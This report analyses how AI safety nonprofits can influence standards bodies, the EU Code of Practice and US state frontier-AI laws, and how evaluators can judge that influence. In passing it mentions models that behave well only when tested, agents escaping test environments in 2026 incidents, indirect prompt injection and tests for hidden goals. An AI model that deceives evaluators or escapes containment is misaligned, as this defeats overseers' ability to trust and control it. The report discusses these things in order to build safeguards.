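Experience since 2024 suggests that written guidance lasts longer than access to NIST. The 2023 framework is still in use, and Task Group 8 could comment on new guidance, but a seat in the original consortium was of little use between the end of 2024 and the summer of 2026. AI 800-1 shows that guidance is vulnerable until it is final. Final guidance is safer, but NIST can revise it without a vote, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity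 and climate change from the framework.

Many countries have to agree to change an international standard, so a new US president cannot withdraw text that a standards body has adopted. This makes zero drafts more useful to safety researchers than their modest subjects suggest. The next change of president is due in January 2029, and an ISO project that started in early 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2030. The standard might not be finished by the time the president changes, but a zero draft that reached a committee in 2027 would at least be out of NIST's control.

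Contributors can also write in terms that will survive a change of government. A proposal for measuring whether an agent obeys a shutdown command fits equally well under safety, security or reliable products. But a group that limits its proposals to what counts as a "demonstrable risk" may stop raising the problems it was set up to address. It can avoid this by publishing its full advice separately and sending NIST the parts the agency can use.

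An organisation with one person to spare will probably get the most from submitting comments and attending workshops. These take days, don't restrict what the organisation can publish, and have continued under both administrations. Consortium membership makes more sense for a group with specialised technical skills, such as biosecurity testing or agent containment, that wants to join a matching task group. Its funder should not count on the task group outlasting the current administration's interest in it.

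## How to tell whether participation had influence

Nonprofits usually describe their standards work by naming a committee, an office or a published document. Such a claim can be true even if the text would have been the same without the nonprofit and no AI developer has changed its behaviour. Anyone judging influence therefore has to ask how far the contribution got and what would have happened without it.

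### Six levels

| Level | What it means | Why it is weak evidence for the next level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Seat | A committee or agency accepts the person as a member | Most members never hold an office |
| 2. Office | The person becomes, for example, project editor | Office holders must carry out the group's decisions, so the wording may not be theirs |
| 3. Identifiable text | Outsiders can trace wording in a draft to the person | The committee can weaken or delete it, or abandon the project |
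| 4. Publication | The traced wording is in the final document | Most standards are voluntary, and many have few users |
| 5. Recognition | A regulator cites the document, or customers demand it | A company may already comply, or may comply only on paper |
| 6. Changed conduct | A developer does something differently because of the text | |

Many committee members do little drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that an officer of one national AI committee said about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. On a committee of 89, the size of the British one, five writers would be about one member in 18.

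Recognition may also not change what a company does. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company "can tick all the boxes" and still cause harm.

A document can reach a higher level than the people who contributed to it. EN 18286 has reached level 5, but someone who attended every meeting about it remains at level 1 or 2 unless outsiders can trace some of its wording to them.

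The levels also miss some kinds of influence. An expert who persuades a group to drop a bad clause adds no wording to the standard, and an engineer from an AI company might change a test after a conversation at a meeting, years before the standard is published.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual question is whether the text would have been there without the safety researcher. Suppose a clause has a 60 percent chance of getting into a standard without her and a 75 percent chance with her. If the clause appears, the chance that it is there because of her is:

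(0.75 − 0.60) / 0.75 = 20 percent

Now suppose a more contested clause has a 5 percent chance of appearing without her and a 20 percent chance with her. She again adds 15 percentage points, but if this clause appears, there is a 75 percent chance that she made the difference. This assumes that her involvement never causes a clause to fail. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the comparison shows why a clause that succeeds against strong opposition is much better evidence of influence than one that everyone wanted.

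The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how hard it is to tell whether participation had influence. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed for Europe to adopt that standard for quality management. After more than a year's delay, JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The experts who resisted could reasonably claim a success, but the companies would probably have lost anyway, because the Commission, whose approval the European standard needed, also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The experts may still have influenced the details of the replacement.

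The European Commission could also have caused other changes that a researcher might claim credit for. It said in its reply to the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. If a vague clause became more specific later that year, the officials' comments may explain the change as well as any nonprofit's comments do.

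### Evidence that outsiders can get

The best public evidence comes from comparing the enquiry draft, which outsiders can buy, with the published standard. The published text should become easier to get once the Commission has cited it, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that this obliges it to disclose cited standards, which now include EN 18286. But the comparison shows only changes made after the enquiry opened, when much of the structure was already fixed.

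Contributors can make their influence easier to trace. CEN and CENELEC generally let experts reuse their own contributions, so a nonprofit can publish a dated copy of its proposed clause before submitting it. If similar wording appears in the enquiry draft a year later, outsiders can compare the two.

Comments are easier to obtain in the United States, where NIST publishes some submissions. In Europe, a national committee's comments are usually not made public, though whoever drafts a comment can often keep a copy.

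Interviews can explain why a group accepted a change. They are harder to check under the European code of conduct, because experts who use information from outside the official minutes need consent to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. An evaluator should try to interview people who opposed the clause as well as the grantee and its allies, because a company employee who says the nonprofit won the argument has little reason to exaggerate its role.

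ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) announced JTC 21's November plenary in Copenhagen and promised a report on its discussions and outcomes. Such reports can help date a decision, even if they don't identify who argued for it.

### The attempt to get the minutes

Minutes would be more useful, but outsiders have so far failed to get them. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Some Commission officials can log into the committee's online folders, but the Commission said the folders identify experts only by the national body that appointed them.

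Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July, according to the Ombudsman's case page. She opened an inquiry with 13 questions on 26 September 2025 and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

In February 2026 the Commission replied that it would have to refuse public access to preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise. That is a good reason to let those companies take part, but not a reason to keep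 their employees' affiliations secret.

Anjinho was not satisfied. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards but not on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more openness. Her request for greater transparency in November 2026 puts pressure on the Commission, but an Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

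A change in the law may do more. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation whose aims include greater transparency, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider it, so an evaluator should not plan on having minutes soon.

### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 has no public membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in the committee. It added people whom other members named in posts and a few from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143.

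| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55 percent of the members Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The count could be wrong, since the group could not confirm every membership and the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect some types of members to report their membership more often than others. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their role, so they may be overrepresented in the count.

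The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other experts. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The second account relies on a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered.

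Much of the disagreement may come from how consultants were classified. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had described themselves as independent, the industry share would fall from 55 to 38 percent, and both claims could be roughly right. A self-employed consultant may really be independent or may have a large technology company as a client, and the questionnaire's public summary does not distinguish between the two.

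A headcount is also weak evidence of who wins arguments. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. But Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes Working Group 2, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group.

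National committees also matter because they cast the votes. The few that publish their membership have even fewer people from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members among the British committee's 89 and about 4 percent on the French one. Neither its figures nor the Commission's have a category for safety researchers.

### The Oxford interviews

Roberts and Ziosi conducted their 50 interviews because they found little public data on who drafts standards and none on who adopts them. They chose a wide range of people, including standards writers, members of competing institutions such as industry consortia, and users in government and business. They interviewed users partly because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them.

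Roberts and Ziosi studied one problem, harmful bias in large language models, and do not present it as representative of all AI standards. They asked which standards existed, whether these suited advanced AI, and whether standards bodies were the right institutions to fill the gaps. They did not follow individual clauses through a committee, so the study is good evidence about obstacles to influence but cannot show that a particular nonprofit had influence.

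Interviewees said civil society, small businesses and the Global South were underrepresented, though one called AI standardization the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. Several doubted that the committees could handle questions of values, since members have to argue on technical grounds. One published ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not directly address fairness.

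Influence is harder to trace when a standard addresses a participant's concern in different words. A nonprofit might argue that a system is unfair, and the resulting clause might cover error rates for different groups. Searching the standard for the nonprofit's own phrases would miss this influence. An evaluator should therefore compare the nonprofit's proposals with what the clauses require, as well as with their wording.

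### A fuller attribution from ISO 26000

ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility, provides an example of better evidence. Its working group drew experts from six groups, including nongovernmental organisations, so participation was easy to document. But one of the clearest cases of influence came from outside the committee.

A draft of ISO's guide, open for comment in November 2009, tied an organisation's responsibility partly to its "sphere of influence". That month John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, publicly objected that being able to influence someone does not by itself make a company responsible for what that person does. ISO published the guide a year later, with a note making the same point under its definition of "sphere of influence".

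Here an outsider can identify the disputed passage, the date of the objection and the change that followed. Because the draft was at a late stage, the change is less likely to have been made anyway. An evaluator would still need to check whether national bodies had independently made the same objection, and ask members of the working group what had persuaded them.

Ruggie had a UN mandate, so a small nonprofit should not expect the same response, but it can copy his method by publishing an objection to a specific clause during an enquiry, when the draft is public. The case also covers events only up to the standard's publication. ISO 26000 is guidance and not meant for certification, and showing that a company changed its conduct because of Ruggie's note would take a separate study.

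### The cases by level reached

The table covers only influence that public evidence supports. "None" means that nothing public places the contribution on any of the six levels.

| Contribution | Highest level shown | Status of the document it was meant to influence | Main obstacle to giving credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI, European risk management standard | 2 (office) | Enquiry draft | The central rule comes from ISO 14971 |
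| SaferAI, international work on testing and AI safety | 2 (office) | Working draft and a preliminary item | There is no public draft to compare |
| MLCommons, benchmarks in ISO/IEC testing standards | 4 (publication), by its own account | Published | The benchmarks are only examples, and others might have served |
| Ziosi and colleagues, 21 recommendations | None | No draft known to use them | One idea was already in a project proposal |
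| Barrett and colleagues, 2022 text for NIST | 3 (identifiable text) at most, as a possible reference | Final guidance | NIST had already raised catastrophic risks |
| Berkeley profiles | None | No particular draft | They partly describe what companies already did |
| AI Standards Lab, risk catalogue | None | Various drafts | Anyone can copy it without credit |
| IAPS, comments to NIST | None | Final guidance | NIST was already working on incidents |
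| Safety nonprofits in the NIST consortium | 1 (seat) | Few public results | NIST does not say who contributed what |

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has the highest entry. None of the safety nonprofits is clearly above level 2. SaferAI's low entry partly reflects confidentiality, so it should not count as evidence that its staff achieved nothing.

The published risk management standard will be only a limited test of SaferAI's work. James Gealy's best opportunities to shape the text came before the enquiry, so comparing the enquiry draft with the final version could miss most of what he did. A funder would learn more from dated copies of the clauses he proposed and an interview with a committee member who disagreed with him.

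## Whether standards are too slow or too weak for frontier risk

Critics of standards work argue that standards come years after the models that worried safety researchers, and that they require only what the leading developers already do. A strict clause with either problem would achieve little, even if outsiders could trace it to a safety researcher. Critics also argue that committees water down strict requirements, that nobody can verify the safety of a very capable system, and that careful developers bear the burden of standards while reckless ones ignore them.

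### How long a standard takes

An ISO standard usually takes 18 to 36 months to develop. IMSM, a consultancy that helps companies adopt ISO standards, says a new one usually takes about three years. The 36-month limit on ISO/IEC projects excludes the time several laboratories spend checking whether a test method gives them all similar results, so a standard that needs such trials can take longer. After publication, the committee can wait up to five years before it has to review the text.

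AI capabilities change much faster than standards do. METR tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 196 days over the full series from 2019.

EN 18286, the first European standard for the AI Act, allows a direct comparison. The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That is 1,147 days:

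1,147 / 196 = 5.9 doublings

1,147 / 131 = 8.8 doublings

If a model could do five-minute tasks when the Commission sent its request, then on the slower trend its successors could do tasks of about five hours by adoption, and on the faster trend, about 36 hours. These figures are extrapolations and do not describe particular models.

The table shows where the time went. iTeh Standards gives 11 June 2026 as the close of the formal vote.

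| Period | Days | Doublings (196 days each) | Doublings (131 days each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the request to the start of the enquiry | 892 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Enquiry | 84 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| From the end of the enquiry to the close of the formal vote | 140 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| From the close of the vote to adoption | 31 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Drafting took the longest, with almost four-fifths of the time passing before the national bodies received a complete draft. Skipping the formal vote, as CEN and CENELEC allowed in October 2025, would have saved less than six months, or roughly one doubling.

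Some of that delay was specific to this standard. JTC 21 had to write much of the content from scratch. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) shows that neither ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001 has an equivalent of the legal compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. The AI Act also had no final text until July 2024. Even counting from then, the standard took about two years, or four to six doublings, so it still developed far more slowly than the models.

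### What ages quickly and what does not

Task length is not a measure of risk, though. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the danger from a model also depends on who can use it, what they want to do and which safeguards they face. In the invented example of attacks on a power grid, safeguards that blocked 99.98 percent of attackers cut the added risk by a factor of 5,000 without any change to the model. A small gain in capability could also raise the risk a great deal if it lets a model complete the one step of an attack that it used to fail.

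How fast a standard goes out of date depends on what it regulates. A rule that the provider must evaluate a system again after a major change applies to a model that does 36-hour tasks as well as to one that does five-minute tasks. But a fixed set of test questions can become useless once models have seen them in training or can answer them all. Bisconti and Galisai add that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance.

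One proposal for keeping standards current is to require providers to test against a library of realistic threats and to refresh that library periodically. The committee can then write a requirement that changes slowly, while testers update the threats as often as they need to.

Process standards become outdated when their assumptions fail. A process that began monitoring a model only at release would have missed the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. But a committee can correct such an assumption in one revision, while a list of tests for frontier models might need a new edition every few months.

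Moving quickly is also risky, because a committee that standardises a method early may pick one that loses out to a better rival, as happened with some early computer network protocols. One drawback of relying on standards, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, is that they inherently favour uniformity over experimentation, and experimentation is valuable in a field that still lacks good tests.

Under ISO/IEC rules, a committee must cancel a project or turn it into another type of document if the market is likely to have settled on another solution by the time the project finishes. The objection that standards are too slow is convincing for specific tests and capability thresholds, which belong in a document that its writers can revise quickly. It is much less convincing for duties such as keeping records, reporting incidents and rechecking a system after it changes.

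### Leaders and laggards

Peter Cihon, the earliest advocate of taking part in standards development, also raised one of the best objections to it. In his 2022 reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, he wrote that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". The most advanced organisations work out good practices, and standards then spread them to everyone else. This raises the minimum but adds little to what the most advanced organisations already do.

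The problem is serious if the first catastrophic model is likely to come from a leading developer. Cihon thought it could be overcome, but said using standards for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would depart from how standardisation usually works.

Raising the minimum is still useful when dangerous capabilities spread from the leaders to other companies, but the standard has to be in place before the others catch up. If a follower is one year behind the leader and the standard takes three years, both will have built models with those capabilities before the standard exists.

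An AI company with advanced capabilities can also lag in risk management. Ziosi and colleagues found, for example, that company frameworks are weaker than existing standards at estimating risks. Makers of medical devices have estimated risks for years, and a standard could bring such practices from older industries to AI companies.

The GPAI Code of Practice already does some of this. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, the Code requires providers to divide the management of systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) into four responsibilities:

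- overseeing the risk
- owning it
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage it
- providing assurance

Providers must also give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and must promote a healthy risk culture. DG CNECT notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. The Code is not a formal standard, but it shows that rules for frontier developers do not have to copy their existing practices.

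Writing such a rule does not ensure that anyone follows it. Mark Nottingham, who has worked on internet standards for many years, argues that standards have influence only when they are implemented and adopted, so "standardising harder" will not improve outcomes. He is writing about technology companies' power over the internet, but the point applies to AI too. If the leading developers decline to use a voluntary standard, the body that wrote it cannot make them.

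Governments can make standards mandatory. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that since 4 March 2026 Australia has required makers and suppliers of internet-connected consumer devices to meet security rules based on an ETSI standard. Standards are good at reaching companies that would never have volunteered, as a law like this does. There is no comparable public case of a formal standard changing what a leading AI developer does. Cihon's objection therefore holds for any safety method that the leading developers would have to invent, but less well for methods that other industries have already tested.

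### What consensus removes

An expert who wants a strict requirement has to persuade colleagues whose employers would pay to comply with it. The working group decides by consensus, and the draft then needs more than a simple majority in a vote of national standards bodies. Both steps give people who want weaker requirements a chance to remove strict ones.

A hypothetical vote shows how much the voting rule alone can matter. Thirty national bodies, all participating members, are deciding how many days of outside testing a developer must allow before release. The most lenient body would accept a requirement of at most one day, the next at most two, and so on up to 30.

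| Rule | Bodies that must accept the number | Highest number of days that can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 16 | 15 |
| ISO/IEC vote, with no more than a quarter against | 23 | 8 |
| Unanimity | 30 | 1 |

The ISO/IEC rule cuts the requirement almost in half compared with a simple majority. In principle, eight strict countries could also block a draft that requires only eight days. But blocking it would leave no requirement at all, which suits a country that wanted no rule and hurts the countries that wanted a strong one. The strict countries' threat to block is therefore less credible.

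European harmonised standards have some protection against being weakened, because a failed vote would also hurt companies that want a presumption of conformity, and the Commission can refuse to cite a weak text. International standards and voluntary American ones have neither safeguard.

The extent of dilution is hard to measure because that would require comparing early drafts with later ones, and JTC 21's early drafts are confidential. The lack of a strict numerical requirement in the final text is weak evidence of dilution by itself, because even a committee with no industry members might leave the numbers to sector standards.

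Not all the public results suggest that standards are too weak. JTC 21 declined to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged for quality management. In January 2026, ETSI published EN 304 223, a security standard for AI, after national standards organisations voted to approve it. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles and requirements that run from secure design to the end of a system's life. They address threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI system will read. The standard builds on an earlier Technical Specification, so the text gained formal status during the process.

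ETSI had an easier task because it was writing about security, where specialists already agree on many controls, and its standard is only a baseline. Committees are most likely to weaken a requirement when it would be expensive for companies that have many experts on the committee and no outside authority can reject a weak draft. A voluntary standard for frontier models fits that description well.

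### When nobody can verify safety

A reader of Karnofsky's 2023 call for case studies objected that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree even about what evidence would be enough. A committee can write down how to check a lift because engineers broadly agree on what makes one safe, but they have no such agreement about a model that might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A certificate for that model would show that the company had followed a procedure, but buyers might take it as proof of safety.

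The difficulty is partly technical. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that for many AI systems nobody can explain the inner workings in a way engineers would accept as proof. Assessors therefore have to rely on tests, statistics and structured arguments.

Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, who sits on JTC 21, replied that the experts can fail to agree. If a standard sets a level of safety and the experts find no way to show that a type of system reaches it, that type cannot comply, though the standard usually doesn't say so. Where the law requires compliance, the company can then never put the system on the market, which for an online system means never letting it interact with people in the EU.

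Holtman thought the most dangerous cases would be the easiest, because the experts would soon agree that they could not define a check for a technology known to make a system wildly unpredictable. He acknowledged that the AI Act would offer other legal routes to the market, but said none would let a company escape all expert scrutiny.

Another reader had seen something similar in medical robotics. The standards in that field cover little machine learning, so a company that wants to use it must make its own safety argument to the US Food and Drug Administration. Many companies avoid that risk by keeping a surgeon in control or using older algorithms. This is one person's account, but it supports Holtman's view that a gap in the standards can keep an unproven technology off the market. That effect also depends on the company needing a regulator's approval.

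The European standards for AI lack two of the things Holtman's argument depends on. JTC 21's draft on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, so there is no common level that a system could fail to meet. A company could set lenient criteria, record that the danger is hard to estimate, judge the remaining risk acceptable and claim conformity, even if no expert knew how to verify that the system was safe.

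The standards are also voluntary, so a company can try to show in another way that it meets the law. Bisconti and Galisai note that EU product rules allow routes ranging from internal control to full quality assurance with an outside assessor. Under internal control, the company's own staff provide the expert scrutiny. General-purpose models have no harmonised standard.

Holtman wrote before the Act was final, and his argument is sound for a standard that demands a result. For example, a committee could write, "The provider shall not release the system unless two independent laboratories have confirmed that it meets the limit in clause 5." If no laboratory had a reliable method, nobody could comply. Such a clause would make the developer bear the burden of gaps in the science, so it would face heavy opposition in a vote.

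Bisconti and Galisai propose a milder standard for cases in which nobody knows the right threshold. It would require the developer to release the system in stages, giving more people access at each stage while watching for early signs of harm. This works if the first harms are small and visible, but it would not help much against a model that concealed a dangerous ability or could do great damage at the first stage.

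### The burden on careful developers

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think standards could make it more likely. One reader of the 2022 argument by O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that a developer who wants to be safe will have to go beyond any standard, so complying with one would only be a distraction. In this reader's view, a developer who doesn't care about standards would lose no time on them and might win the race.

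Suppose a voluntary standard requires four weeks of outside testing before each release. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 16 percent in those four weeks. A developer that followed the standard would fall behind by that much if its rivals did not wait. If a law made every developer wait, the developer would lose no ground to its rivals. The objection is much stronger against voluntary standards than against binding ones.

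A standard can also save a careful developer work. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company following one needs less trial and error to find good practices, and they want standards to come with guides that keep implementation costs low. Another reader, who worked on standards, expected the leading developers to want to be seen taking part, because they would have plenty of money and be under public scrutiny. This reader cited the success of the protocols behind the web.

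The critic answered that those protocols had countless security flaws, which engineers fixed only after something had gone wrong, a poor model for a danger that might not allow a second attempt. The discussion then turned to encryption, where several messaging services share one open protocol, so many users benefit when someone fixes a weakness. The critic accepted that standards could help with security but still expected them to distract from alignment.

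Neither of them had data, and no study appears to have measured how much time AI safety staff spend on compliance. The answer probably depends on who does the work. Security engineers and compliance officers can carry out most of a security or record-keeping standard, but a standard on testing for deception would need the same few researchers who are trying to solve the problem.

Late standards have already put careful companies at a disadvantage in Europe. The original August 2026 deadline was extended by 16 months, which favored companies that had done nothing over those that had already spent money preparing.

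Once the duties begin, they will apply to both companies, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. But they will not cover a reckless developer that stays out of the European market, or harm that occurs inside a laboratory before there is anything to sell.

### Which frontier problems are ready for a standard

Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent people can apply with consistent results. A good way to sort the problems of frontier AI is by whether such methods exist for them.

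| Problem | Ready? | What a standard could require | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Common data fields, deadlines and a named recipient | Whether the developer notices the incident |
| Security | Yes, as a baseline | Controls such as those in EN 304 223 | Whether they would stop a hostile government |
| Records of what agents do | Yes | Logs that reveal tampering and cover every use of an outside tool | Why the agent did it |
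| Audit procedure | Yes | Evidence in an agreed order, with each claim linked to a test or record | Which result is good enough |
| Responsibility within the company | Yes | Named people with enough resources for each task | Whether management listens to them |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Disclosure of methods, uncertainty and differences between runs | Which tests to use, and what score is too high |
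| Limits on catastrophic risk | Partly | A stated limit, with reasons | What limit society should accept |
| Detecting deception or hidden goals | No | A record of what the testers tried | Whether the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it |
| Controlling a system more capable than its overseers | No | Little beyond general precautions | Almost everything |

The problems marked "yes" matter. If an agent escapes from a test, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which tools it used, what instructions it gave them and what they returned. Bisconti and Galisai propose that a standard specify log entries for this information. With a common format, a second company could search its own records for the same behaviour within hours.

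The existing security work needs to be extended to cover catastrophic risks. ETSI is preparing a Technical Report on applying EN 304 223 to generative AI. According to IDM, the report will focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. A safety researcher who wanted better protection against the theft of a dangerous model would have a sound base, but would have to argue for including the topic.

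It is harder to judge whether tests for dangerous capabilities are ready to standardize, because models do not give identical answers each time. Bisconti and Galisai propose that reproducibility should mean that the measured property stays stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. If one laboratory finds over several runs that a model completes 12 to 15 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a second laboratory finds 13 to 16 percent, a committee could write their method into a standard. If the second laboratory finds 40 percent, the method needs more research, because standardizing it would give official status to an unreliable measurement.

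Bisconti and Galisai say of their own proposals that "none of these requirements solve AI safety in the abstract". Two laboratories could not yet be expected to repeat any test for deception or hidden goals with confidence. Researchers could run a trial to find out when that changes. One group would train several models, give some of them a hidden goal and pass all of them to two laboratories that do not know which are which. If both laboratories reliably picked out the same models using only the written method, a committee would have a method to standardise. The committee would still have to ask whether a goal that researchers planted is as hard to find as one that arose by accident.

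## Opportunity cost: standards work against other uses of the same people

The opportunity cost of standards work is what the same person would otherwise have achieved. For example, a researcher who spends a year working full-time on a standards committee could have spent it helping to develop a test for hidden goals. The cost depends on what the alternatives have produced and whether they are still available.

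### The GPAI Code of Practice

Drafting the GPAI Code of Practice took a little over nine months, from an online meeting on 30 September 2024 to the final text on 10 July 2025, while the standard EN 18286 took more than three years. Farrell and Emborg, who work on AI policy at the nonprofits Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, say more than a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the Code.

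Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs turned the comments into a text, and several of them were safety researchers. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who with O'Keefe and Leung co-wrote the 2022 argument for standards work, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Marta Ziosi, who has studied both standards and company frameworks, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. The chairs and vice-chairs had more control over the wording than a project editor has.

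The chairs were unpaid, to protect their independence. Farrell and Emborg call the time commitment significant but do not say how many hours it took. If all thirteen worked half-time, they spent about five person-years in total, not counting the time of the consultants who supported them or the people who sent comments.

Ten of the Code's twelve commitments are in its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. In August 2025 an estimated 11 companies worldwide provided models above the computing threshold. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must:

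- write a framework that covers evaluations, risk categories and safeguards
- identify the systemic risks, with advice from internal and external experts
- decide whether those risks are acceptable, using defined tiers and a safety margin
- submit a report on the model

It must also report serious incidents quickly, protect whistleblowers and keep its safety records for at least ten years.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not on the list. No formal AI standard has comparable public support from frontier developers.

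A signature does not prove that a company has changed its conduct, and the Commission may struggle to check. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Farrell and Emborg report that people who helped draft the Code, along with academics and civil society groups, wanted the office's responsible units to have almost three times as many staff as they had in mid-2025.

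The Code is a strong example of what safety researchers can achieve outside a standards committee, but chairing its drafting is no longer possible. Someone deciding today would have to compare a committee seat with the remaining options, such as a job at the AI Office or work on a future revision of the Code.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states passed laws on frontier developers within a year. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

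| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number of people killed or seriously hurt that makes a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
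| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |

These laws deal much more directly than JTC 21's standards with the risks that most concern safety researchers. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

Illinois also shows how quickly outsiders can change a bill. On 13 May 2026 a state senator objected that the bill would let his neighbour carry out the audits. Within about a week, legislators added amendments on who may do an audit and what it should cover. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* names the advocacy group Secure AI among those whose recommendations and requests shaped the amendments. The governor signed the act on 6 July. By contrast, a comment on a JTC 21 draft may be deferred to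 the next edition.

There is also some evidence that the laws affect developers. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The framework does not show that OpenAI tests its models differently.

The fines are small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum in Illinois and New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher figure is at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so a federal law could still override them. A fair comparison with standards work would also have to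 include the effort people put into bills that failed.

### Testing, company frameworks and research

Some safety researchers could work at a government institute. CAISI's evaluators can test some developers' models before release and find a specific danger while the developer still has time to act. Sitting on a standards committee doesn't give researchers this access. The drawback is that whichever government is in power decides which risks the evaluators look for.

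The Illinois law could soon create more work for independent auditors, but it is unclear who is qualified to do it. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, points out that large accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but still have to build knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialised evaluation labs have that knowledge, but they test models and do not normally certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers, which could disqualify them if money is involved.

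A researcher at an AI developer can help write its frontier safety framework and the tests it relies on, and see the result within months. The company can weaken the framework just as quickly, although all three states now require large developers to publish one. Illinois also requires them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Technical research is harder to value than the other alternatives to standards work because much of it leads nowhere but a single success could matter a great deal. Some standards, such as any on testing for deception, also depend on technical research being done first.

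### What surveys of the field show

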